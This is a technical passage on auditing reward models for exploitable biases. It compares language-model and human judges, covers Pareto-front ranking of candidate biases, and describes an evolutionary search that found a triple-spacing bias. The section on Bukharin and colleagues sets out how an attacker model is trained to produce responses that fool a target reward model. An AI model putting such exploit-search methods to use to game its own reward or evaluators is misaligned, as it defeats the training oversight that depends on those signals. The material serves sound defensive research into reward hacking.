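
A related safeguard is to edit two different responses in opposite directions. If the reward model favours an attribute, adding it to a response that lacks it should raise the reward, and removing it from one that has it should lower the reward. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires both results before accepting an explanation of a reward model's preference.

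Suppose the attribute is worth d points and the rewriter's polish adds c points to anything it edits. Then

change on adding = d + c, and change on removing = −d + c.

An attribute with no effect can pass the first test on polish alone, but it will then fail the second because polish raises the reward there too. To pass both, d must be larger than c in absolute size. Half the difference between the two changes equals d, so the polish cancels here as well. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for FsfairX's choices, 46% passed the test of adding the attribute and 36% passed both tests, so about a fifth of those that passed the first test failed when the attribute was removed.

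In one example, He and colleagues use the question "Why can cattle fly?" to examine the effect of answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a poor response raised the reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from a good response lowered it from 7.06 to 5.75. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the first also made the response more correct. The poor response had said, confusingly, that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't naturally do so, and the added sentence gave a clear correct answer. The good response still said at the end that cattle can't fly, even without its direct opening. Some of the larger gain may therefore be due to correctness.

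Removal is also harder to do cleanly. When He and colleagues only told a model to make each edit, GPT-5-mini rated the additions 9.4 out of 10 on average and the removals 8.0. The rating for removals rose to 9.3 when they first discarded attributes that did not clearly separate the two responses and then showed the rewriter which passages to change. Like double rewriting, a two-way test can't separate an attribute from something that always appears and disappears with it.

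### Synthetic or real prompts

The choice of prompts matters as well as the responses. Wang and colleagues considered using public logs of real conversations from WildChat and LMArena. They found it hard to extract coherent, non-toxic groups of prompts that also covered many topics, so they generated their own. Generating prompts also lets an auditor produce as many examples as needed of a situation that is rare in the logs.

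However, generated prompts may not resemble what people ask, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They may not even fit the topic. Wang and colleagues print five randomly chosen prompts from the topic of help with unethical behaviour. One is about whether public libraries offer free films, and another is about how to stream legally and safely on public Wi-Fi. One candidate bias on this topic is adding a checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or the police. A judge would rightly dislike that checklist in an answer about library films, so off-topic prompts could lower the judge win rate and make the attribute look worse than it is.

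Real prompts also have a drawback, because auditors usually filter them. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only inoffensive, grammatical, single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, which leaves out long instructions, pasted documents and careless typing. They still had to generate the prompts for flattery. A sensible compromise is to search with generated prompts, then measure the few surviving attributes again on real prompts from the same topic. The second measurement needs far fewer prompts than the search, so an auditor can select them by hand.

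## Choosing the judge and testing it

Once the pairs exist, the auditor has to choose a judge to compare them. The options are a language model like the one Wang and colleagues used, people, a second reward model, and tasks with known answers. They differ in cost and, more importantly, in which errors they leave undetected.

### Four kinds of judge

A strong language model can compare two responses on almost any topic, but its verdicts match people's only moderately well, and a larger model is not always a better judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several models on PandaLM, a set of comparisons with human labels. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human label on 72.8% of them, while DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, agreed on 64.8%. A model with 8 billion parameters, which they had trained specifically for judging, agreed on 76.8%.

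Individual human votes are noisy too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each one. The two annotators whose labels they kept gave the same verdict (first, second or tie) on 66.5% of the pairs. An auditor therefore needs several votes per pair or many pairs per attribute, which is too expensive to do for every candidate in a search.

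If the judge is a second reward model, its scores show the size of a disagreement as well as its direction, but it may have learned from the same labels as the first model. For example, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested all learned from the Skywork comparisons, so checking them against one another would reveal little about faults in those comparisons.

Tasks with known answers can also test the judges themselves. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) used school mathematics problems to test eight language model judges for a bias towards long answers. Each judge first chose between a correct worked solution and a wrong one of similar length. The researchers then cut the correct solution down to its final number and asked again. On 31.3% of the problems, the judge switched from the right choice to the wrong one. They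 found smaller effects when they gave the correct answer a gloomy tone and the wrong ones a cheerful tone (15.0%), and when they told the judge that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer (12.5%).

A test like this exposes an error even if every model and every person shares it, but only where an answer key exists.

### How much the choice matters

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to be "not particularly important" as long as the model is capable and broadly shares human values. They reason that the biases they found are plainly undesirable, which readers can check in the paper's example responses.

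The judge's verdicts are convincing when they are lopsided. One follow-up test added specific but invented details to answers about events that never happened. The details raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the response with the added details in only 15.6% of pairs (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 18.4%). Another judge would have to reverse about a third of all the verdicts to bring that figure up to 50%.

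Win rates closer to one half are less reliable. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix of model families on a panel of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. Individual judges can differ even more. In the test with shortened mathematics answers, GPT-4o chose the correct number 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 23%. A win rate of 0.39, like the political disclaimer's, might not stay below one half with a different judge.

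A bigger gap in the argument is that it covers only attributes the judge disfavored. Wang and colleagues also read the final candidates and kept only those that people would find undesirable. This step could catch attributes the judge had wrongly disfavored, but not those it had wrongly favored, because the search had already discarded them.

Newer models still often disagree with people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three current low-priced judges with human labels on 5,003 judgments, each applying one written criterion to one text. The table shows how often the judges matched the human label on four of the nine data sets.

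| Material | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, yes or no | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | |
| Chatbot replies about health, yes or no | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | |
| Assistant replies, graded | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 60.0% (constant guess) |
| Essays by language learners, graded | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% (one human rater against the others) |

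The essay figures are low partly because the judges graded more harshly than the human raters. The human raters put 36.3% of the essay judgments in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Harshness that affects both responses equally would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, so the essay figures probably exaggerate the error in J(A).

### Errors that the judge and the reward model share

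An audit can't detect an error that the judge shares with the reward model, and testing more pairs won't change that.

A language model judge would probably miss a bias towards flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their pairs of responses. The judges preferred the more flattering response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. With a judge win rate that high, flattery could not meet the definition of a bias, however strongly a reward model favoured it. Both the judges and the reward models also chose vague answers much more often than people did.

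Models' errors also overlap on questions of fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A more accurate judge's remaining errors may therefore be less independent.

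Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a different design would make different errors. They used Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. Running it on all 5,003 judgments cost about six cents, compared with roughly $2 to $20 for the language model judges. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets and checked how the three language model judges had answered the same items. Those judges had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The figure was still 94.8% with more expensive models from the same companies. Combining the judges' votes did not reliably beat the best single judge.

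Some of these errors may be disagreements about the grading rules, because the human raters worked from different instructions. Many of the errors were also on items where the raters disagreed with one another.

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. This matters because a rewriter has edited one response in each pair, and one of Wang and colleagues' rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5, is from the same family as their judge.

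Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favor responses from their own model family, using four families of open models. A judge from each family compared responses from all four on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Because a judge may pick its own family's responses often simply because that family writes best, the researchers compared each family's support from its own judge with its support from the other three. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

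Earlier reports probably exaggerated how much models favour their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge often picks its own wrong answer on questions it can't solve, where it may just be guessing. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was sometimes substantial. On one set of general requests, it was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 model but 11.9 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter version.

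The effect is probably small in Wang and colleagues' audit, because the rewriter usually changed only a few words. The effect would also raise the judge win rate for Claude Haiku's edits, so it could hide a real bias but would not make the audit find a false one.

### Why a search collects the judge's mistakes

A judge can be right about most attributes and still be wrong about most of the biases a search reports. Suppose a search tests 1,000 attributes that the reward model favours. Twenty of them make responses worse, and the judge correctly flags all 20 as harmful. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless ones, or 49. The search then reports 69 biases, of which 49 (71%) are the judge's mistakes.

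Testing more pairs averages out the judge's random errors but not its consistent biases. If the judge is biased against informal greetings, for example, responses that contain them will have a low win rate however many pairs are tested. A significance test would then confirm the judge's bias, but not whether people share it.

A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. If their errors were independent and equally common, the second judge would flag two or three of the 49 harmless attributes that the first judge flagged, and nearly 90% of the remaining reports would be real biases. If the second judge repeated 80% of the first judge's mistakes, 39 false reports would remain and only about a third of the reports would be real. The search also misses real biases that the judge shares with the reward model. If the first judge wrongly favored 8 of the 20 harmful attributes,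 as the reward model does, the search would report only the other 12, along with the same 49 false reports.

An iterative search can make this worse by proposing variations on its best candidates. If the judge was wrong about a candidate, it will often be wrong about the variations too.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse a related problem. In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses which comparisons to label so that it can learn a reward from fewer labels. For a comparison z, let δ(z) be the judge's probability of choosing the first response minus the probability that people would choose it. Let X(z) be the difference between the two responses' features. The judge's errors distort the learned reward through the average of δ(z)X(z), which is b₀ in the reference data. If the algorithm picks comparison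 z with ω(z) times its usual frequency, the average becomes

b = b₀ + E[(ω(z) − 1) δ(z) X(z)],

where E is the average over the reference data. The second term can be large even when b₀ is zero.

For example, suppose the first response in every pair has a list and the second does not, so X(z) = 1. Suppose also that the judge overrates lists by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points in casual chat. If the reference data are half coding and half chat, the errors cancel. But if the algorithm takes 80% of its comparisons from coding and the rest from chat, the average error is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of lists.

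Calibrating the judge beforehand doesn't prevent this. Calibration makes the judge's errors average to zero across reference comparisons that it gives the same probability, but selection can change the mix of comparisons that get that probability.

Du and colleagues tested several selection rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 17 judges. They measured regret, the loss from using the resulting policy instead of one based on human preferences. A rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, produced nearly three times as much regret as random selection. Their own rule, which allows for the judge's errors, produced 29.1% less regret than a matched rule that ignores them.

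The formula does not apply directly to a bias search, because the search selects attributes and doesn't fit a reward model. But it involves the same kind of selection, so an auditor can't assume that a judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons will hold for the attributes the search selects.

### Searching the judge for biases

An auditor can also search the judge itself for biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, do this with comparisons in which the better response is already known. They start with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and repeat these steps up to four times:

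1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites each worse response to add a bias picked at random from the library, while trying to keep its answer the same.
2. The judge compares the rewritten response with the better one and explains its choice.
3. Whenever the judge chooses wrongly, it explains its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees and merges duplicates.
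5. The teacher adds each new bias to the worse responses in JudgeBench, a separate set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the library.

Lai and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found 14 to 48 biases in each. One bias was overvaluing new or unusual information. On average, adding these biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench from 42.5% to 49.4%, close to the error rate of guessing.

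The rule for accepting a bias is weak, because any rise in the error rate counts and there is no significance test. A rewrite with no real effect would still change some verdicts in each direction, so it would pass nearly half the time. If such rewrites changed a fifth of the verdicts at random on JudgeBench's 620 comparisons, those that passed by luck would show an average rise of about 1.4 points. The reported average is well above that, so luck can't explain all of it, but some of the biases on each list are probably spurious.

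Length may explain much of the rest. In a check on another benchmark, the rewriting made the worse responses about a third longer and raised two judges' error rates by 21.5 and 20.0 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the responses back to their original length, the increases shrank to 3.0 and 1.4 points. Most of the effect disappeared with the extra text, though they conclude that length is not the main cause. The cuts may also have removed the added bias, so this check doesn't settle whether length is the main cause.

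The number of biases the search finds also depends on the teacher. For Llama-3.1-8B, it found 29 with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher but only 9 with GPT-OSS-20B.

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They used ten biases first found in their smallest judge to make 6,200 variants of the JudgeBench comparisons. They kept those that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first, then checked them by hand, which left 1,178. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these, and four of the five models tested did no better than guessing. The fifth, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on only 20.4%.

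These error rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every comparison was one that another model had already judged wrongly. But they show that biases found in a small, cheap model can also cause errors in much stronger ones. An auditor could run such a search on the judge before auditing the reward model, then ask people about any attribute on the resulting list.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

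Four checks cover the main problems.

1. Show each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time and changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random guessing would cause at most 50% of verdicts to change, so the judges were partly following position. Counting a changed verdict as a tie removes this effect, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs and pulls J(A) towards 0.5.
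2. Report wins, losses and ties separately. A J(A) of 0.5 could come from an even split or from a judge that calls everything a tie. Awuni and colleagues dropped one model, Falcon 40B, that declared a tie in 88.5% of cases.
3. Compare the judge with people on candidates from the search. The sample should include attributes that the judge liked as well as those it disliked, because otherwise it can't reveal a blind spot that the judge and the reward model share.
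4. Add a second judge from another model family, and send the pairs on which the two disagree to people. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence, since they may share the error.

The human-labelled sample used to choose a judge has to be large enough to tell the candidates apart. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) needed a judge to test a method that turns a few preference pairs into a written prompt. They sensibly chose one from a different family from their other models and rotated the order of the responses over three passes. But they selected this judge, GLM-5.1, using only 80 labelled pairs from three data sets. It got 14 of 20 mathematics pairs right, while a leading closed model got 10 and was replaced as the main judge. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence for choosing between them.

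An auditor can also use the human sample to correct J(A). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for judges that label answers right or wrong, and it also works for pairs without ties. Let θ be the share of pairs in which people prefer the response with the attribute. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge agrees with people when they prefer that response, and q₀ the probability that it agrees when they prefer the other. Then

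J(A) = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so θ = (J(A) + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and J(A) is 0.55, the corrected share is 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. The judge appears to favor the attribute, but people dislike it on balance, so the uncorrected figure would hide a bias.

The correction adds uncertainty because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. With 100 human-labelled pairs of each kind, the 95% margin on that 0.42 is about ±0.10, even if the judge compares unlimited pairs. If people judged a random sample of 200 pairs instead, the margin would be about ±0.07, so for this attribute the auditor would do better without the judge. If the judge agreed with people 95% of the time in both cases, the margin from the correction would fall to about ±0.03.

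The correction also needs fewer human votes if the auditor can reuse one human sample for many attributes, but this works only if the judge's error rates are similar across them. Those rates probably differ a lot between attributes such as spacing and flattery. Suppose people split evenly on flattery while the judge chooses the flattering response 80% of the time. If q₁ is 0.9, then q₀ must be 0.3, and the formula divides by only 0.2, which makes any sampling error in J(A) five times larger. The auditor should therefore rely on human votes for flattery.

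## Ranking candidate biases on two objectives

A search produces far more candidate attributes than an auditor can follow up, so the auditor needs them ranked. Each attribute A has two measurements, the average rise in reward, R(A), and the judge win rate, J(A). Wang and colleagues treat the ranking as a two-objective problem and look for attributes with the highest possible R(A) and the lowest possible J(A).

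Ranking by R(A) alone would place many attributes that are not biases near the top, because a reward model is supposed to give higher scores to what people like. For example, adding a silent version of each TikTok idea earned one of the larger gains, but the judge showed almost no preference for or against it. If an auditor ordered the 17 final candidates by average gain across the three rewriters, triple spacing would come only twelfth, although it has the lowest judge win rate.

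Ranking by J(A) alone fails too, because many bad attributes score poorly with both the reward model and the judge. In one round of the search, "contains repeated or doubled words" had a judge win rate of 0.00, the best possible value for this ranking, but it lowered the reward by 0.76 points.

### Dominance and fronts

Some comparisons between candidates are easy. Candidate P dominates candidate Q if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one:

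R(P) ≥ R(Q) and J(P) ≤ J(Q), with at least one of the two strict.

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Take six invented candidates:

| Candidate | R | J | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.45 | none | first |
| B | 2.0 | 0.30 | none | first |
| C | 1.2 | 0.02 | none | first |
| D | 1.0 | 0.10 | C | second |
| E | 1.5 | 0.35 | B | second |
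| F | 0.5 | 0.20 | C, D | third |

A has the largest effect on the reward, and C has the lowest win rate. B lies between them on both measures, and no other candidate matches or beats it on both. The front does not rank these three, because choosing among them would require deciding how much effect on the reward to give up for a lower win rate.

If a search needs more candidates than the first front contains, it can remove that front and find the front of the remaining candidates. Without A, B and C, nothing dominates D or E, so they form the second front, and F forms the third. This procedure is called nondominated sorting. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, a widely used search method built around a fast version of it.

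Suppose the search can keep four candidates. The first front fills three places, leaving one for D or E. Wang and colleagues give such places to the candidate with the higher R, so the search keeps E. That choice is debatable here because the judge objects to D much more consistently than to E.

### Filtering before the fronts

In practice Wang and colleagues remove weak candidates before they compute any fronts. Each round of their search goes through these steps:

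1. Measure R for every candidate on a fresh batch of prompts.
2. Drop up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest R, but never drop one whose R is above 0.
3. Measure J for the remaining candidates on the same prompts.
4. Drop up to 30%, starting with the highest J, but never drop one whose J is below 0.5.
5. Fill the available places front by front, giving ties to the higher R.

The limits in steps 2 and 4 protect candidates that already lie on the right side of the line. If 10 candidates enter step 2 and only two have a negative R, the filter removes at most those two. In the six-candidate example, it would remove none.

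Because the filter uses percentages, it can also keep candidates with a negative R. If seven of the 10 have a negative R, the filter drops the worst four and keeps the other three. This mattered for triple spacing, which descended from spelling errors (R = −0.40) and the doubled words mentioned above (R = −0.76), both of which the reward model penalized. A rule that required a positive R in every round would have ended that line of candidates before it reached spacing. Doubled words also had an advantage in step 5, because a candidate with a win rate of 0.00 can be dominated only by another with the same win rate and a higher R.

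The reward model filters candidates first because it is cheaper to run than the judge. Skywork-V2-8B has 8 billion parameters and scores a response in a single pass, while each verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a paid request, and these requests were the search's main cost. A typical middle round has 80 candidates, less any duplicates, made up of 16 survivors and four variations on each. With one pair for each of 32 prompts, judging all 80 would take 2,560 comparisons, and the first filter can avoid up to 1,024 of them. It does not reduce the amount of rewriting, because measuring R already requires the edited responses.

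### Weighted sums and limits

A simpler approach is to combine the two measurements into one score,

R − λJ,

and keep the candidates that score highest. Here λ is the number of reward points that the auditor would give up to lower the win rate from 1 to 0. With λ = 4, a win rate that is 0.10 lower makes up for 0.4 points of reward.

In the example, no value of λ puts B first. B beats A only if

2.0 − 0.30λ > 3.0 − 0.45λ, which requires λ > 6.67,

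and B beats C only if

2.0 − 0.30λ > 1.2 − 0.02λ, which requires λ < 2.86.

The two conditions cannot both hold. A comes first for every λ below about 4.19, and C comes first for every λ above it, so B never does. On a graph of R against J, the straight line from C to A passes through R = 2.37 at B's win rate of 0.30, and B lies below it at R = 2.0. A weighted sum never ranks a candidate first if the candidate lies below such a line, even if it is on the Pareto front.

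This matters less when the search keeps several candidates. With λ = 4 the top four are A, C, B and D, so B is kept, and D takes the place E had under front-by-front selection. But the auditor has to choose λ before seeing the candidates, and a poor choice can exclude good ones. With λ = 20 the top four are C, D, F and B, so A is replaced by F, which two other candidates dominate.

The other common approach, the ε-constraint method, turns one objective into a limit and optimises the other. An auditor might look for the highest R among candidates with a win rate of at most 0.40, which gives B. A limit of 0.45 gives A, and a limit of 0.25 gives C. Repeating the search with different limits recovers the whole front. A limit is also easier to interpret than λ, because "the judge rejects it at least 60% of the time" means the same thing for any reward model. However, a tiny measurement error can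 exclude the top candidate if its win rate is close to the limit.

### An objective that mixes the two

Bukharin and colleagues combine a weighted sum with a limit. Their attacker, the language model that they train to fool a reward model, writes single responses, so they need to score responses instead of attributes. Their outside check is a second reward model. The attacker maximises

R₁ − λR₂, subject to R₁ > T(x),

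where R₁ is the target reward model's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to prompt x. They standardise both models' scores first.

They arrived at this formula by way of a simpler one, which maximised the size of the disagreement between the two models under the same limit. The trouble is that two models can disagree widely about a response that they both like. These invented scores show how each part of the final formula helps:

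| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Size of gap | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 5 | 2 | 3 | −15 |
| Only the target likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Both models dislike it | −3 | −4 | 1 | 37 |

The attacker should find the second response, but the size of the gap and R₁ − R₂ are both 3 for each response, so neither measure distinguishes it from the first. A λ well above 1 gives a low score from the second model much more weight than a high score from the target. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

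But a large λ gives the best score to the third response, which is rubbish. The limit excludes that response by requiring the target to rate a response above the starting model's average. Bukharin and colleagues found that removing the unequal weights cut success under their strict rule from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the limit cut it to zero.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, including those that break the limit. These receive R₁ − C, where C is a constant meant to keep their rewards below those of responses that pass. Because R₁ is still part of the reward, the attacker learns to move towards the limit even while its responses break it. The appendix lists C as −25, but subtracting −25 would raise the rewards of failing responses, so the amount subtracted is presumably 25.

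The same mixture can rank B first among the six candidates. A limit of R > 1.4 leaves only A, B and E, which score −1.5, −1.0 and −2.0 with λ = 10. The limit removes C, and the heavy weight on J then puts B above A.

### Lucky estimates

All these rules treat R and J as exact, but a search estimates them from small batches. Wang and colleagues used 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in the others. On political questions, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.39 ± 0.31 points over 240 measurements. With one pair per prompt, the margin would be about ±0.85 for 32 prompts and ±1.2 for 16. The search measured an increase of only 0.41 in the round that produced triple spacing, while the final test measured 1.27 with the same rewriter.

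Triple spacing survived despite bad luck in measurement, but selection more often favours candidates whose measurements were lucky. Suppose 48 candidates all have a true R of 1.0 and a true J of 0.40, and the search measures each on 32 pairs. The highest measured R will be close to 2.0 and the lowest measured J about 0.2. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the first front will contain four or five candidates on average, and only chance will distinguish them from the rest.

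Selecting candidates from beyond the first Pareto front gives those that scored poorly through bad luck another chance. Wang and colleagues also measure the surviving candidates again in the next round, on new prompts, so a candidate that got through by luck would need to be lucky repeatedly to stay in.

Luck also favours attributes whose effects vary a lot from one response to the next, since their averages are more likely to come out extreme. Two candidates from questions about the model's consciousness show how little can separate them. With GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, the final test gave these results:

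- Cognitive psychology vocabulary: R = 2.22 ± 0.46, J = 0.21.
- Short explanations in brackets after technical terms: R = 2.16 ± 0.31, J = 0.36.

The vocabulary dominates the explanations, but its lead in R is only 0.06 points, far less than either margin of error. The vocabulary's effect was far smaller with the other two rewriters, while the explanations still gained about 1.5 points. An auditor could avoid relying on such a small lead by ranking candidates on the lower end of the interval for R and the upper end of the interval for J. The explanations would then lead on R, 1.85 to 1.76, and neither candidate would dominate the other.

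### Scale and near-duplicates

Fronts are more practical than weighted sums because they depend only on the order of the candidates on each measure. Doubling every reward doesn't change the fronts, but an auditor using a weighted sum would have to double λ as well. The auditor would also need a new λ for each reward model.

Other kinds of rescaling can change the fronts. If the auditor divides each attribute's R by the standard deviation of its reward changes, steady effects rank higher and erratic ones lower. The bracketed explanations would then rank above the vocabulary. Dividing this way helps an auditor find preferences that hold from response to response, but the plain average is more useful for an auditor who cares about the total reward on offer.

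A front can also fill up with versions of one idea. Suppose double, triple and quadruple spacing have (R, J) values of (1.1, 0.01), (1.2, 0.02) and (1.3, 0.03). None dominates another, so all three could be on the front even though they reveal only one fault. Wang and colleagues reduce this duplication by having a language model group candidates with similar meanings before each round of measurement.

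NSGA-II spreads out its choices differently. Virginia Tech's *Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm (NSGA-II)* describes sorting candidates by front and then by "crowding distance", which favours those with few neighbours on the graph of scores. This would keep a range of trade-offs between R and J, but it would not detect duplicates, because two spacing attributes would count as far apart if their scores differed. It would also treat unrelated attributes as neighbours if they had the same scores.

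Training an attacker on a single objective makes the problem harder because it rewards the attacker for repeating whatever works. Bukharin and colleagues describe their own examples as "not very diverse".

### Earlier searches for disagreement

The idea of looking for cases where two evaluators differ most comes from vision research. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares formulas that predict how good a distorted image looks to people. Testing the formulas on a fixed collection of images is unreliable, because even thousands of images cover almost none of the possible ones. The method therefore uses a computer to create the images that best distinguish two formulas.

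Their method holds the score on one formula fixed and finds the images with the best and worst scores on the other. One formula was mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of the original. The other, SSIM, compares the structure of the two images. Starting from a noisy copy of a photograph, the computer searched among images with the same MSE for those with the best and worst SSIM scores. It then held SSIM fixed and searched for the best and worst MSE. People saw each pair beside the original and chose the better image. If they can easily tell which is better, the formula that gave both images the same score must be wrong.

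Five people judged 200 such pairs twice each. At medium and high levels of distortion, they told the pairs with equal MSE apart much more easily than the pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better. Wang and Simoncelli note that the search can get stuck before it reaches the true extremes, so a pair that people can't tell apart proves little. Likewise, if a search for reward model biases finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

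Holding one evaluator fixed would also expose a fault that the method above misses. If a reward model gives valid and fabricated proofs the same score, R(A) for "the argument is fabricated" is 0, so the attribute doesn't count as a bias, however strongly the judge prefers valid proofs. An auditor could look for such faults by searching for attributes with R(A) near 0 and J(A) far from 0.5.

*I Am Going MAD* (2020) adapted the competition to image classifiers. It searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which the classifiers disagree most, rather than creating new ones. Wang and colleagues' search is closer to this version because it chooses among proposed attributes instead of optimising a text directly.

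Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, push two models in opposite directions at once. They might look for an image that model 1 reads as a 7 and model 2 reads as a 3. Writing p₁(7) for the probability that model 1 assigns to a 7 being present, they score an image by the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p₁(7), 1 − p₁(3), p₂(3), 1 − p₂(7) }.

The computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise this score. Because the score is a minimum, a strong result on one number can't make up for a weak one on another, the way it could in a weighted sum. An auditor could rank attributes the same way after scaling both measurements to a maximum of 1. If R is divided by 3 and 0.5 − J by 0.5, B and C tie for first among the six candidates with 0.40. A gets only 0.10 because its win rate is barely below one half.

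No person can agree with both models about a controversial image, so every answer counts against at least one model and possibly both. When Golan and colleagues generated these images for two ordinary digit classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one model confidently classified them as a 7 and the other as a 3.

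## Running an iterative search with language models

Wang and colleagues use an evolutionary search to produce the candidates for ranking. The search alternates between varying the candidates and selecting among them, and it runs separately for each of the 20 topics.

### The algorithm

For one topic, the search goes through these steps:

1. Sample responses to the topic's prompts from six open models, five of which have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the wording is, is set fairly high at 1.0.
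2. Score the responses with the target reward model.
3. Show a language model several responses to the same prompt, with scores, and ask it for features that separate the high scorers from the low ones.
4. Group proposals with similar meanings, leaving 64 candidates.
5. Measure R and J for the candidates on a batch of prompts, using a rewriter to add each attribute.
6. Keep 16 candidates, using the filters and Pareto fronts from the previous section.
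7. Have a language model write four variations, or mutations, on each survivor. It receives the attribute, its history in the search and the other survivors.
8. Put the survivors and their mutations together, merge duplicates, and return to step 5.

The search measures candidates in five rounds, using 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in each later round. After the fifth round, it keeps 10 candidates for final testing. Because survivors compete with their own mutations, a bad mutation wastes some measurements but does not replace its parent.

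### What the proposal prompt conceals

In step 3, the program reverses the rewards by subtracting each one from the highest in the group, so three responses with rewards of 7, 4 and 1 appear with scores of 0, 3 and 6. It then prompts for specific features that are more common in the low-scoring responses, which are the ones with the highest original rewards.

Wang and colleagues reverse the rewards to steer the language model towards attributes that people may dislike. A model that has to explain why a response scored well will tend to mention virtues such as clarity or thoroughness, but it will look for faults if the same response appears to have scored badly. The reversal can't create a false bias, because step 5 uses the true rewards.

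They also do not tell the model that it is looking for reward model biases. This presumably makes the model less likely to list well-known biases, such as length and flattery, without studying the responses.

Even careful proposals are often wrong. In their two-way tests, He and colleagues rejected more than 60% of GPT-4o's explanations for each of three reward models. A plausible explanation is therefore unconfirmed until the auditor has tested it.

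### Counting candidates and calls

The first round measures 64 new candidates. Each of the next four measures four mutations on each of 16 survivors, so the total is

64 + 4 × (16 × 4) = 320.

With the survivors included, each later round measures 80 candidates. Assume that each candidate needs one rewrite per prompt and that the program finds no duplicates to merge. One topic then takes

64 × 16 + 4 × (80 × 32) = 11,264 rewrites.

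The reward filter removes at most 40% of these pairs before the judge compares them. With one verdict per pair, that leaves about 6,800 to 11,300 judge calls per topic, or 135,000 to 225,000 for 20 topics. Showing the judge every pair in both orders would double those figures.

Proposing new attributes is cheap by comparison, since the whole search needs only 64 mutation calls per topic if one call returns all four mutations of a survivor. The judge is the largest expense. If each verdict takes 1,000 input tokens at $3 per million, the judge would cost $20 to $34 per topic, or roughly $400 to $700 for all 20, and more if it writes out its reasoning. Using fewer prompts per round would save money but make the measurements noisier.

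### From spelling errors to triple spaces

The triple-spacing bias shows what mutation can add. Its line of descent has four members:

| Attribute | Result during the search |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors | R = −0.40 |
| Repeated or doubled words | R = −0.76, J = 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | led to the next mutation |
| Triple spaces between words | R = +0.41 |

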